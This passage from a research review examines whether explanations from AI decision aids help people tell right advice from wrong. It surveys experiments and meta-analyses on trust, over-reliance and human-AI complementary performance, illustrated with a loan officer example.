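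Neither study included a group without the tools, so the data scientists might have missed just as much on their own. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those who had explanatory charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't help either. Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once their understanding seems good enough, and a tidy chart may make them stop too soon. Accurate answers tended to come with lower confidence and more scepticism, so a designer who chose the tool users felt surest about might well choose the wrong one.

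### Ratings and stand-in tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such ratings predict how well people make decisions. They also tested a common shortcut in explanation research, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. The shortcut is cheaper than a realistic trial, and researchers hope that explanations that do well in it will also do well in realistic trials.

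Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right for 75 per cent of the photographs. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people saw the correct answer and the explanation and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

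| | Stand-in task | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

A team that relied on the stand-in task would have concluded that people trust similar plates more and perform equally well with both. If it had run the real task but asked only about trust, it would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either explanation.

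Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People in the stand-in task had to study the explanations and found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making a real decision could skip an explanation that looked demanding and accept the recommendation, and they may even have taken its complexity as a sign of competence. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the participants were online workers judging photographs of food, and the experiment compared only two designs. It shows that trust ratings can favor the wrong explanation, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

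### Is more trust worth having anyway?

The same experiment also suggests that more trust can help. People who judged the meals without the AI were right 46 per cent of the time. With its recommendations but no explanations, they were right 68 per cent of the time. The AI itself was right 75 per cent of the time, so some of them were rejecting good advice. With explanations, they trusted the AI more and their accuracy rose to 74 per cent. In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues present explainable AI as a promising way to get more people to adopt AI. More trust is a benefit where people wrongly refuse a good system, as the paper mill operators did with their automatic controllers.

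Greater trust helps only when the system is accurate enough to justify it. Suppose a loan officer judges 60% of applications correctly on her own, and the model judges 74% correctly. For every ten extra decisions she hands over to the model, chosen without regard to whether it is right, she gains 1.4 correct decisions on average. If a recession makes the old data a poor guide and the model's accuracy falls to 50%, she instead loses one correct decision for every ten. The bar chart would look as orderly as before, and the officer might trust it just as much, but an up-to-date accuracy figure would fall.

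Atf and Lewis accept this point and emphasize making systems trustworthy rather than winning users' immediate trust. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) also makes appropriate trust the goal. In its experiment, 218 people rated job applicants with help from an algorithm. Those who saw explanations felt they understood the algorithm better, but they also stayed closer to its scores when the scores were wrong.

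## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

In most controlled experiments with lay people, explanations haven't helped them tell right advice from wrong. They have usually led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether or not it was right, though a few experiments have had better results. This would mean the bar chart leads the loan officer to agree with more of the 74 right recommendations in every hundred, but also with more of the 26 wrong ones.

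### Why early experiments looked successful

In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. People given an AI's predictions and explanations were right about 75 per cent of the time, a large improvement but still below the 87 per cent the AI achieved alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in eight earlier studies. People did better with an explained AI than they did alone, but the AI would have done better still without them. Four of the tasks were:

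| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting incomes | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging the fat in meals | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Pricing apartments | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

As with the loan officer and her model, people are likely to do better by following a much more accurate AI more often, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Someone who switched to the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it about a hotel review would have gained 36 correct answers per hundred.

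Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, looked at Lai and Tan's results separately for right and wrong predictions. The explanations had made people more willing to accept both, and accuracy rose only because right predictions far outnumbered wrong ones.

Other research had the same weakness. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) cites a dozen papers, on subjects from reoffending to low blood oxygen during surgery, to show that people with AI help usually do better than people alone but seldom better than the AI alone. To find out whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, researchers need to use a task on which people can sometimes beat the AI and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

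### Predicting incomes

Zhang and colleagues chose a task that people could do nearly as well as the AI. Seventy-two online workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A number next to each fact showed how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. Participants practised on 20 people and then judged another 40, each time giving their own answer before choosing between it and the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

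The participants' own answers were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI's 75 per cent. The model would have scored about 84 per cent on an ordinary sample, but the researchers deliberately included many cases where its confidence was low.

Half the participants also saw how confident the AI was, shown as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. Participants who didn't see this score switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI was over 80 per cent confident, and seemingly a little less often when its confidence was below 60 per cent. Designers hope for this kind of calibration, which also appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

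However, final accuracy did not improve. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. A low confidence score was a correct sign that the AI might be wrong, but people's own answers were no better. When the AI was highly confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to switch to its answer made little difference.

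The researchers also tried giving people information that the AI lacked. Half the participants used a model trained without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and were told on screen that they had this extra information. They relied on the AI about as much as the other participants did, and their final answers were no more accurate relative to the AI's.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart much like the loan officer's. Orange bars showed which facts made a high income more likely, and blue bars showed which made it less likely. People could have gauged the model's confidence from the chart, because orange and blue bars of nearly equal total length meant the model was close to undecided, but they didn't seem to do so. They switched to the AI's answer about as often at every level of confidence, much like people who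 saw neither chart nor score, and their final answers were no more accurate.

Nine people saw the chart, nine saw the confidence score, and nine saw neither. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, people who saw the score switched significantly more often than people who saw the chart. The experiment tests only indirectly whether people could tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers split their results by the AI's confidence and not by whether its advice was right.

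### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people can see the whole model, rather than a bar chart explaining one prediction. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups' estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

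The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight. People who saw the two-fact version in full became better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for the unusual layout, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

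| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did people correct the error less when they saw the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no reliable difference with it |

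Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This would explain why the effect disappeared when people had already estimated the price themselves or saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The model also greatly overpriced a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula estimated that apartment's actual price less accurately, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. People with any version of the model priced it less accurately than people without a model.

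Participants could see the number that explained the model's error throughout. The formula on their screens added $350,000 per bathroom, so it would obviously overprice a small apartment with three, and the researchers had used that number to design a case the model would get wrong. Someone looking for a model's weak points can therefore learn a lot from seeing inside it. Participants, who were pricing one apartment after another, apparently didn't use the formula the same way.

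These experiments were large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. But they used one kind of model and one neighbourhood. The clearest evidence about errors comes from a few very unusual apartments, whereas most of the loan officer's 26 wrong recommendations would concern applicants who look ordinary.

### When the AI is about as good as its users

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that people would gain little by simply following it.

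| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decided | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Which of four answers is right? |
| Cases per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Form of explanation | Highlighted text | Highlighted text | A short written argument |

The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained separately for each kind of task. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone. The rest saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of these also saw one of several kinds of explanation. The simplest kind supported only the AI's answer, for instance by highlighting words that made a beer review seem positive. A two-sided explanation also made a case for the next most likely answer. An "adaptive" explanation was one-sided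 when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

Everyone who had an AI also saw its confidence, so the experiment tested whether explanations add anything to a simple percentage. To give people a reason to think for themselves, the researchers paid a bonus on the review tasks to participants who got more than 90 per cent right. Participants could not reach that score by copying the AI, which was right 84 per cent of the time.

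People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, meaning they did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. The improvement over people working alone was about a fifth on the law school questions but only about 2 per cent on book reviews.

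No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. With one-sided explanations, people were right on 88 per cent of the beer reviews.

When the AI was right, people who saw an argument for its answer did better than people who saw only its confidence, but when it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and law school questions. These effects almost cancelled out in the overall scores, which can happen even if an explanation makes people much worse at catching errors. For example, the AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If someone accepts one more of the 42 correct judgments and one more of the 8 incorrect ones because of an explanation, her score stays the same, but she misses another eighth of the AI's mistakes.

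Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw one-sided explanations did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. People found most of the AI's mistakes on this task easy to spot, and everyone learned after each review whether their answer had been correct. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed some obvious errors and become more cautious. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for the law school test. Their account is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

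#### Arguing the other side

The adaptive explanations were meant to make people doubt the AI when it was likely to be wrong. For each kind of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half of the cases where it was less confident. Adding an argument for the other answer in those cases made people agree with the AI less often, as intended.

Explaining both sides when the AI was less confident didn't significantly improve people's accuracy, because the AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews. To benefit, people had to disagree with it on the other seven specifically, and the two-sided explanations apparently gave them more reason to doubt the AI without showing them which answers were wrong. The AI's eighth mistake was among the 25 reviews it was more confident about, where people saw only the case for its answer.

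One of the researchers also chose highlights for the reviews by hand, picking a short, convincing phrase for each side. These explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions than the automatic ones, but people liked them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the adaptive version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A designer who relied on these ratings would probably have kept the explanations, just as one who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong display in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meal photographs.

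In the sample of comments on how they had used the AI, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used the highlights to read the review more quickly. This saves time, but people who only skim the highlighted words may miss the sentence that shows the AI is wrong.

#### How much the experiment can show

Participants saw the advice together with the case, so the researchers couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR. Seeing the advice before deciding may also have anchored people to it, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were online workers reading short texts, so the results may not apply to specialists who know the subject well.

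Other work also supports the finding about explanations. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law school task, using a different method, traced nearly all the lost performance to people following the AI on the wrong questions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve accuracy. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations didn't significantly affect this ability.

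### Experiments with better results

Other studies are less discouraging. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated ten results from five earlier experiments on explanations and appropriate reliance. Three were positive, three negative, and four showed no effect. The tally partly depends on what counts as an improvement, because they classed Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations as a positive result even though these did not significantly improve accuracy.

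#### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Four of the ten results come from *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which tested the same kinds of explanation on two different tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

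Each participant judged 32 cases, answering once before seeing the AI's prediction and again afterwards. Some saw only the prediction. The others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: feature contributions like those in the loan officer's bar chart, similar past cases, counterfactuals, or feature importance, which shows how much each fact affects the model's predictions in general.

Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The results differed greatly between the two tasks. In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. When people judged defendants, feature contributions helped them trust the AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues' table lists no such benefit for the other three kinds of explanation.

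This is good news for the loan officer, who has the right sort of chart and knows a lot about loans. A bar in the chart helps a reader spot an error only if they have some idea how long it should be. Most people have a view on whether a defendant's age should count for much, but few could say how much altitude should count towards a prediction of spruce.

However, the comparison doesn't prove that knowledge made the difference, because the two tasks also differed in subject, data and model. People also only reported that they knew more about reoffending, and an online worker may feel sure that a fact about a defendant matters and be mistaken. Stronger evidence would be a study in which the same explanations, on the same task, helped only people who had learned the subject.

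#### Following more good advice without following more bad advice

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 participants judged hotel reviews. With explanations that showed which words had influenced the AI, participants whose first answer was wrong more often switched to the AI's correct advice (RAIR). There was no reliable change in how often participants whose first answer was right kept it when the AI's advice was wrong (RSR).

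Taken at face value, this result means that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If explanations had only made people more willing to agree with the advice, RSR should have fallen as RAIR rose. The experiment was better suited to the question than Lai and Tan's study of the same kind of task, because each person answered before seeing the advice.

But finding "no reliable change" doesn't show that there was no change. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to right advice 10 percentage points more often and to wrong advice 6 points more often. An experiment of moderate size might detect the first change and miss the second, especially if the AI is rarely wrong on cases the person had right. The explanation would then seem to help people tell right advice from wrong, when it mostly made them more willing to agree. To rule this out, researchers need to test whether explanations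 increase switching to right advice more than switching to wrong advice.

### Judging the price of used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues included this test in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria decided whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each person judged 16 cars from real online listings, and three independent experts had established the correct answers.

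The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers asked it to assess each car separately from the photographs, from written specifications such as mileage and age, and from everything together. All participants saw the overall recommendation, which was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Half also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also saw written explanations, so each of the four conditions had 60 people.

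| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall recommendation, with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate assessments, with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The researchers' main measure was the share of correct decisions, which they call "appropriate reliance". Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate assessments. The combined effect was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

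The middle columns show that the improvement came from people following right advice more often. Across both comparisons, explanations raised the share of right advice they followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent. That fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people got better at catching errors. A test found no reliable difference between the effects on right and wrong advice.

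Since three-quarters of the advice was right, people could do better just by agreeing more. Even in the best condition, they made fewer correct decisions than the 75 per cent they would have reached by following every recommendation. People overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent, so they were wrong to reject the AI's advice about twice as often as they were right.

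People followed nearly 10 percentage points more of the right advice with the fullest screen than with the barest, but they overrode more than 8 percentage points less of the wrong advice. If they had simply become more willing to agree with everything, the two changes would have been equal in size.

#### When the photographs and the specifications agree

Showing people that the separate assessments disagreed made almost no difference to how often they overrode wrong advice. They overrode it 46.7 per cent of the time when they could see the disagreement and 46.2 per cent when they could not. The researchers had expected the separate assessments to be most useful in these cases. If the photographs suggested a fair price and the specifications suggested a high one, a careful buyer would have good reason to look again.

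Seeing the two assessments agree raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement was no sign that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

The mistake was natural, because agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside the experiment. But both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same error twice, so their agreement was less informative than agreement between two independent appraisers. Participants also got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn that agreement in this experiment was no evidence that the advice was right.

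## What do the results show when they are pooled?

On average, explanations add very little to how well people decide with AI advice, and most of the improvement over working alone comes from the advice itself. The evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments and can therefore detect effects that most single experiments are too small to measure.

Experiments use different scoring scales, so researchers convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

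Heterogeneity is how much the true effect differs between experiments. The usual measure, I², is the percentage of the variation in results that sampling error doesn't account for.

### What explanations add to AI advice

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people by how many cases they classified correctly. People with an AI that explained its output did better than people with no help by 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people with an AI that gave no explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

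Suppose loan officers' scores typically vary by ten correct decisions per hundred. An officer with a recommendation and a bar chart would then get about five more decisions right per hundred than an officer with no help, but only about one more than an officer with the recommendation alone. A researcher who made only the first comparison would credit the chart with the recommendation's contribution. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* warns that its own data would have seemed to show that explanations improve decisions if the experiment had left out the group with predictions alone.

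The correlation of 0.20 between explanations and stated trust is equivalent to about 0.4 on the same scale. Explanations therefore seem to affect trust more than they affect performance, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

I² was 86 per cent for the comparison with no help and 50 per cent for the comparison with unexplained AI. When Haag removed five outliers from the second comparison, the average hardly changed (0.10), but I² fell to 15 per cent. Explanations therefore made a similarly small difference in most of these experiments, and a few unusual results caused much of the disagreement.

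Explanations also appeared to help more in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study, checking for instance how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In studies at low risk, explanations added 0.05 to performance, which is not statistically significant. They added 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk.

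The estimate of 0.28 is uncertain because only four of the 33 studies were at high risk. Without those four, however, the overall benefit drops to 0.07, with an interval (−0.01 to 0.15) that includes zero. The ratings were also fairly lenient, because a study without a published analysis plan could still count as low-risk if it had no other problems. Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09.

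The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Compared with unexplained AI, feature attributions added 0.11, examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. Only the figure for feature attributions was significantly different from zero, but that isn't a good reason for a designer to prefer them. Differences this large between the three types could easily arise by chance, and the interval for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) includes benefits larger than 0.11. Haag suspects, though the meta-analysis didn't test it, that an explanation helps when it suits the mental work a task requires, so the same type could help with one task and hinder another.

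Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had only nine articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They too found that people did better with explained AI than with no help, and that explanations added little to AI advice. The added benefit was about as small as in Haag's estimate but not statistically significant, probably because they had so few articles. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, reports that they also found explainable AI more effective with text than with tabular data. A loan officer's screen shows mostly tabular data, such as income, debts and payment record.

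### Accuracy without discrimination

Haag's figures measure how many decisions people got right, which can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, an officer might be unable to tell which of the 40 disputed recommendations were right. If a chart led her to follow 65 per cent of them instead of 60, she would still get one more decision right. That gain is about the size of the average benefit in Haag's analysis, if scores vary as much as assumed above.

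The average effect can also be close to zero when an explanation has helped people tell right advice from wrong. With interface B in the same example, the officer followed 24 of the 30 right recommendations in dispute and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and made 76 correct decisions. Suppose a new explanation led her to follow 21 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The share she followed would fall from 80 to 70 per cent for right advice and from 80 to 50 per cent for wrong advice. She would clearly be better at telling them apart, but she would still make 76 correct decisions, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect.

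Haag acknowledges that accuracy does not measure how well trust is calibrated. To pool results on how well people tell right advice from wrong, researchers would need experiments that report the two cases separately.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) set a higher standard by asking whether a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone. They call this synergy, which is the same as complementary performance. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

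On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but much better than people alone. Both results can occur when the AI performs much better than its users, as in Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with explained AI, against person alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
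| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with explained AI, against person with unexplained AI | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The 0.64 may be too high. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro et al., 2024, preprint) reports signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which people did better with AI than alone. The same tests found no sign of publication bias in the −0.23.

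Explanations had no significant effect on the shortfall, which was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. This is a weaker test of explanations than Haag's, which compared groups within the same study, because many of the experiments with explanations also used different tasks and AI systems from those without. Still, both analyses found that explanations make little difference on average. Showing the AI's confidence didn't significantly change the shortfall either.

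It mattered far more who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single paper by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
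|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That may be true, but they also have more of the AI's errors to correct. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, people would be right and the AI wrong on about 22 of every 100 bird photographs and 15 of every 100 hotel reviews. People could therefore gain more on the bird photographs even if they were equally good at judging when to overrule the AI on both tasks.

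The results also differed by type of task. People and AI together fell short by 0.27 when they chose between options or estimated a number, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task is significant, but the 0.19 gain is not significantly above zero, and only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. All the experiments date from before July 2023, so the averages may not hold for people working with current language models.

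Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. In three of the experiments, the researchers gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one of these, physiotherapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists and 87 per cent for the AI without their input. In another, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse ones than people working alone. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better.

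### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this advice gives up on explanations too early. They reviewed the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues had used and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so they weren't told the right answer after each case.

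Without feedback, it is hard for users to learn what an explanation reveals about the model's errors. Suppose the loan officer notices that some charts have a very long bar for existing debts. If she finds out after each case whether the recommendation was right, she may discover that the model is often wrong about applicants with long debt bars who have recently paid off a loan. Without that feedback, she is just as likely to be persuaded by the long bar.

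The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11), so the combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. There was stronger evidence for a difference between these two conditions, as the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference in studies with explanations as if it made none. In studies without explanations, feedback made no reliable difference.

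Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. Those 10 may have differed from the others in ways that also favoured synergy, so the pooled results don't show that feedback made the explanations useful.

An earlier version of the re-analysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), lists the ten papers, five of which tested explanations. One is by Bansal and colleagues, who chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to beat either alone, with or without explanations. Another is *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* In both papers, people had feedback and explanations, but the explanations helped them little.

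To check for other causes, Berger and colleagues added to their model, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions. But one of those factors records only whether people or the AI did better alone, not how close they were, so it can't fully account for a choice like Bansal and colleagues'.

The wording of the claim has also softened. The May 2026 version said that explanations increased synergy "only" when people could learn from feedback. The version published that September replaced "only" with "mainly", described the results as correlational and called for experiments that vary feedback directly.

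A bank might find it hard to apply the result even if feedback is the cause. All 370 results came from laboratory or online studies, where a researcher can reveal the right answer within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

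### Did participants have enough information to decide well?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, object to how researchers interpret many of these experiments. They argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

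Their main example is an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants know that it is right 80 per cent of the time. They lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Participants who also see an explanation follow more of the AI's wrong advice than those who don't. The researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

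But nobody told the participants how often flights were delayed. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of "delayed" is right 80 per cent of the time, and participants should follow it. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the same prediction is right just 31 per cent of the time, because false alarms about the many punctual flights outnumber correct warnings about the few delayed ones. Participants should then book the flight anyway. They also see a figure for "the model's confidence in its prediction", but the description is too vague for them to know exactly which probability it gives.

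Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. The studies also often compared people with a perfect score that even an ideal reasoner could not have reached with the information available.

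Hullman and colleagues argue that if participants use what they already know about flights, the experiment partly tests whether their beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. Two people could reason equally well but score differently because one had guessed the rate of delays correctly.

The objection weakens claims about people's reasoning more than claims about an interface's effects. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations, and those people follow more wrong advice, the explanations caused the difference. Hullman and colleagues accept causal conclusions of this kind. But the result doesn't show that people reasoned badly, because following the AI may have been the best choice given what they knew. Haag's 0.09 is still an estimate of what explanations added in the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues' shortfall of 0.23 is a real difference in performance, but some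 of it may be due to poor instructions rather than poor judgement.

The objection also makes it harder to apply the averages to a workplace. A loan officer usually knows roughly how many borrowers default and what a bad loan costs, so she could make better use of an explanation than a participant who knows neither. She could also do worse for reasons a short online task wouldn't reveal, such as a heavy workload.

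### What reusable study designs would fix

Results are hard to pool partly because nearly every research team designs its own experiment. Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no control group, and another eight because their authors didn't supply the figures needed to calculate an effect. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar that set out to develop reusable designs for testing explanations. One speaker, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names. Another speaker, Nava Tintarev, noted that researchers had rarely repeated each other's studies.

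Vaccaro and colleagues want the field to agree on benchmark tasks, payment schemes and measures, and to share raw data in one place. If several teams used the same task and the same control group, differences between their results would be more likely to come from the explanations. Shared data on individual decisions would also let researchers see whether people improve over a session, which they can't tell from an average over all trials.

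Shared experimental designs would help with the problem of missing information only if they specified what to tell participants. Hullman and colleagues recommend explaining how decisions will be scored and giving people enough information to estimate the probability of each outcome, such as by showing them past cases with known results. They also recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker before recruiting anyone. If it would gain almost nothing from the AI's advice or the explanation, the experiment can't show whether people use them well.

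Results would be easier to pool if researchers agreed on accuracy as the common measure, but a shared design would also need the two-step protocol and separate results for right and wrong advice. Stumpf and colleagues also caution that no set of measures suits every use, so a design for loan decisions might need substantial changes before researchers could use it in an intensive care unit.

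## Why do explanations often fail to expose errors, and when do they succeed?

Most explanations fail to expose errors because they give people no quick way to tell that the AI's advice is wrong. People catch more mistakes on the few tasks where explanations do provide a quick check. Researchers disagree about why people miss errors on the other tasks. For example, a loan officer who accepts an AI's wrong advice to reject an applicant may have glanced at the explanation's bar chart and felt reassured, or decided that a proper check would take too long. She may also have studied every bar and found nothing to show whether the applicant would repay.

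### Automation bias

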